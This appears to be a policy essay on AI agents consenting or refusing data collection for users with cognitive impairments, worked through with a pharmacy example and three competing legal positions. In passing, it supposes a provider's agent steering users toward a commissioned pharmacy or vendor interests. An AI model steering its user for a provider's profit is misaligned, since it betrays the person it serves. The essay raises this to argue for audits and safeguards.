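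If the Council's text is adopted, a website could ask Ray about the same cookies three times a year, and an agent helping him would have to respond to every banner. The text would also expressly let companies develop AI with personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, without consent, as long as people could object, so an agent's ability to object for its user would matter more than its ability to agree.

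### The case for agents as support

The disability-rights case for delegated consent starts from the UN committee's view that states must support people in using their legal capacity. The right to make a contract is of little use to someone who can't complete the web form. An agent could help the many people who have no trusted friend to ask, or who would rather not tell a friend which medicines they take. Pattison and colleagues point out that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get, from lawyers and personal assistants. Someone whose personal assistant accepts cookies for him doesn't have to prove that he understands them. The prosthesis argument holds that a decision can still be a person's own when a human supporter does part of the thinking. If so, the same could be true when software does it.

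The biggest problem is that a company usually provides the agent. The UN convention requires support to be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, but the provider might earn a commission from the pharmacy or want Ray's data for itself. Freiberger warns that a privacy assistant could end up serving vendors' interests. A biased agent could steer a million people in the same direction, far more than a biased friend could mislead. Software is at least easier to test than a human supporter, because an auditor could give the agent the same request with and without a commission and compare its recommendations.

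Errors matter less while Ray is in the conversation, because he can say "No, I meant the other pharmacy." If the agent agrees to something while he is asleep, he can't correct the mistake in time. This looks more like substitute decision-making than support, unless the agent is following an instruction that Ray understood and meant. The argument from legal capacity is therefore much stronger for letting an agent explain, recommend and pass on answers than for letting it decide.

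### The case for letting agents refuse but not accept

An agent needs very little authority to refuse data collection on a person's behalf, because a refusal leaves the person's data where they were. The GDPR also treats refusal and consent differently, letting people use automated means to object to some uses of their data but requiring a deliberate act for consent. California requires companies to respect Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that can refuse third-party tracking.

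An agent that refused tracking by default would probably suit most people. noyb estimates that 3% to 10% of people want companies to track them online, but that misleading banners get up to 90% to agree. These are a campaign group's figures, but even if they are fairly inaccurate, always refusing would match people's wishes far more often than the banners do.

An agent that always refuses can make more mistakes than one that tries to predict its user's answers. Suppose Ray gets 50 requests a day and would refuse 45 of them. An agent that refuses them all makes five mistakes, while one that predicts his answers with a 2% error rate makes one. But none of the five mistaken refusals gives anyone his data, whereas the predicting agent's mistake might hand over his medical history. A provider also has less opportunity to profit from an agent that can't say yes, though it might still make the agent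 refuse competitors' requests and show Ray its own.

Refusals can also cause harm. A pharmacist who can't see Ray's other prescriptions may miss a dangerous combination of medicines. If the agent declines every research invitation, it excludes him from studies just as an entry criterion would. The agent should therefore refuse optional tracking outright but leave requests about health or research for him to consider. Ray still has to give any consent himself, which leaves him with the decisions he is most likely to find difficult.

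### The case against delegation the user can't understand

*Delegation Rights* explains that an agent's authority comes from its user, and the strongest protective argument is based on this. If a woman with a severe intellectual disability has never understood that the program on her tablet makes agreements for her, she hasn't authorised any. If those agreements counted as her consent, a company could use agents to get agreement from people who can't consent, and its records would look in order. She also couldn't notice a bad agreement or complain, because she doesn't know the program makes them. Ruling out delegated consent in cases like hers would remove a provider's reason to sign up people who don't understand what they are signing up for.

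Someone would have to check whether users understand, and a provider that loses a customer each time a user fails has a reason to make the check too easy. Testing only people with a diagnosis would be unfair, and a strict check could cause other problems. A user who fails might lose access to the pharmacy, or a relative might log in as that user and accept everything, leaving no record of who decided.

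These are good reasons to ask every user a few simple questions, but they don't give an agent the authority to agree on a user's behalf. Under the protective view, an agent could still read a request aloud, refuse tracking and, when the user understands the question, pass on her answer. A person with legal authority to decide for her could also use the agent, and would be responsible for what it agreed to.

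### Appointing, supervising and removing an agent

People can sometimes validly appoint someone else to make decisions they can't make themselves. In 1988 an English court held that people who could no longer manage their own affairs could still grant a power of attorney if they understood what it would do. Many people with Alzheimer's who can't consent to a drug trial can still name a proxy.

People usually choose a human proxy they have known for years, but Ray may have had his agent for a month, and its provider can replace the underlying model overnight. He should at least understand that the agent can say yes to companies for him, what it may agree to, that it makes mistakes, and how to stop it. A supporter could ask, "Can it spend your money? Can it give anyone your records? What would you do to stop it?" If he understands that it can spend his money but not that it can share his records,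 his appointment should cover only spending.

English law doesn't let Ray make an AI agent his attorney, because an attorney must be an adult or, for property and money, a trust corporation. This matters because an ordinary agent's authority generally ends when the principal loses mental capacity, while a lasting power of attorney continues. A public body also registers attorneys and investigates concerns about them, and a court can remove them. No such body oversees commercial AI agents. If Ray's dementia gets worse, his agent could go on accepting terms for years.

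His standing instructions should therefore expire, perhaps every six months, unless he renews them after answering the same simple questions. If he can no longer answer them, a human attorney or a court-appointed deputy could take over the account.

In the meantime, a friend Ray has chosen could see a monthly list of the agent's agreements and pause the agent, but couldn't give it more power. The friend might spot an agreement Ray would never have made, such as joining a loyalty scheme, but couldn't tell whether the agent steers all its users towards one pharmacy. An independent auditor could find that out by testing the agent with invented users.

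Ray should be able to stop the agent at any time, even if he could no longer appoint it. But he might stop it by accident or because he was annoyed, and his tablets might then stop coming. A stop button should prevent new agreements at once but keep existing deliveries going until a person has spoken to him. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a withdrawal may not reach every other agent involved in a task, so Ray's agent should keep a list of everyone it has given his data to and ask each of them to confirm that they have stopped using it.

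### Registering with the pharmacy

Suppose Ray can explain that his agent may spend up to £30 on his usual tablets, but can't explain what most data-sharing settings do. With a friend's help, he has given the agent a standing instruction: "Say no to extras. Ask me about my health." The agent's provider gets £5 for each new customer it brings to the pharmacy.

| Request | Agents as support | Refuse but not accept | No delegation without understanding |
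|---|---|---|---|
| Optional cookies | The agent refuses, as Ray instructed | The agent refuses | The agent refuses |
| Terms of sale | The agent explains them and may accept within Ray's limit | The agent may accept the sale, but no data sharing in the terms | The agent may accept the sale, because Ray understands the spending limit |
| Medical records | The agent explains, recommends and passes on Ray's answer | The agent asks Ray and shares nothing until he says yes | Ray answers if he understands; otherwise someone with authority decides |
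| Research invitation | The agent explains it and helps Ray reply | The agent saves it for Ray and can't enrol him | The researchers have to get consent from Ray or follow the rules for people who lack capacity |

Under all three positions, the agent can refuse the cookies, because Ray loses nothing by refusing and it fits his instruction. The positions would differ if he had asked his agent to accept cookies that count visitors. Someone who sees agents as support might let the agent accept them, but under the other two positions Ray would have to answer himself, at least until he understood what he was delegating.

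Before accepting the terms of sale, the agent should tell Ray what he will pay, when the tablets will come and how to cancel. It should also tell him about the £5 and show him another pharmacy. Suppose a clause in the terms lets the pharmacy use his order history to train AI. Morel and colleagues explain that consent under the GDPR must not be a non-negotiable part of terms and conditions, so accepting the sale shouldn't count as consent to the training. The agent can't cross out the clause on a web form, but it could send the pharmacy an objection or suggest a pharmacy without such a clause.

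The request for medical records probably has two purposes. The pharmacist wants to check that Ray's medicines are safe together, and the company may want to analyse his records for its own use. The agent should separate these purposes and ask, at a time of day when Ray is usually alert, "Can the pharmacist see your other tablets, to check they are safe together?" He may well understand this, and if he says yes, the agent can pass that on. It can refuse the company's own analysis because it is an optional extra. If he doesn't understand the question, the agent shouldn't answer it for him under any of the three positions. It should ask the pharmacist to phone him, or contact his attorney if he has one.

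The research project will train a model to predict which patients will miss their tablets. The agent shouldn't enrol Ray, but his instruction to say no to extras doesn't clearly cover research about his health, so it shouldn't decline for him either. It could tell him about the project in two sentences and ask whether he wants to hear more. If he does, it could ask the researchers for an easy-read sheet and a phone call, and remind him to invite his friend to listen in. The researchers would still have to explain the project and check what he had understood, because the agent would have told them only that he wants to hear more.
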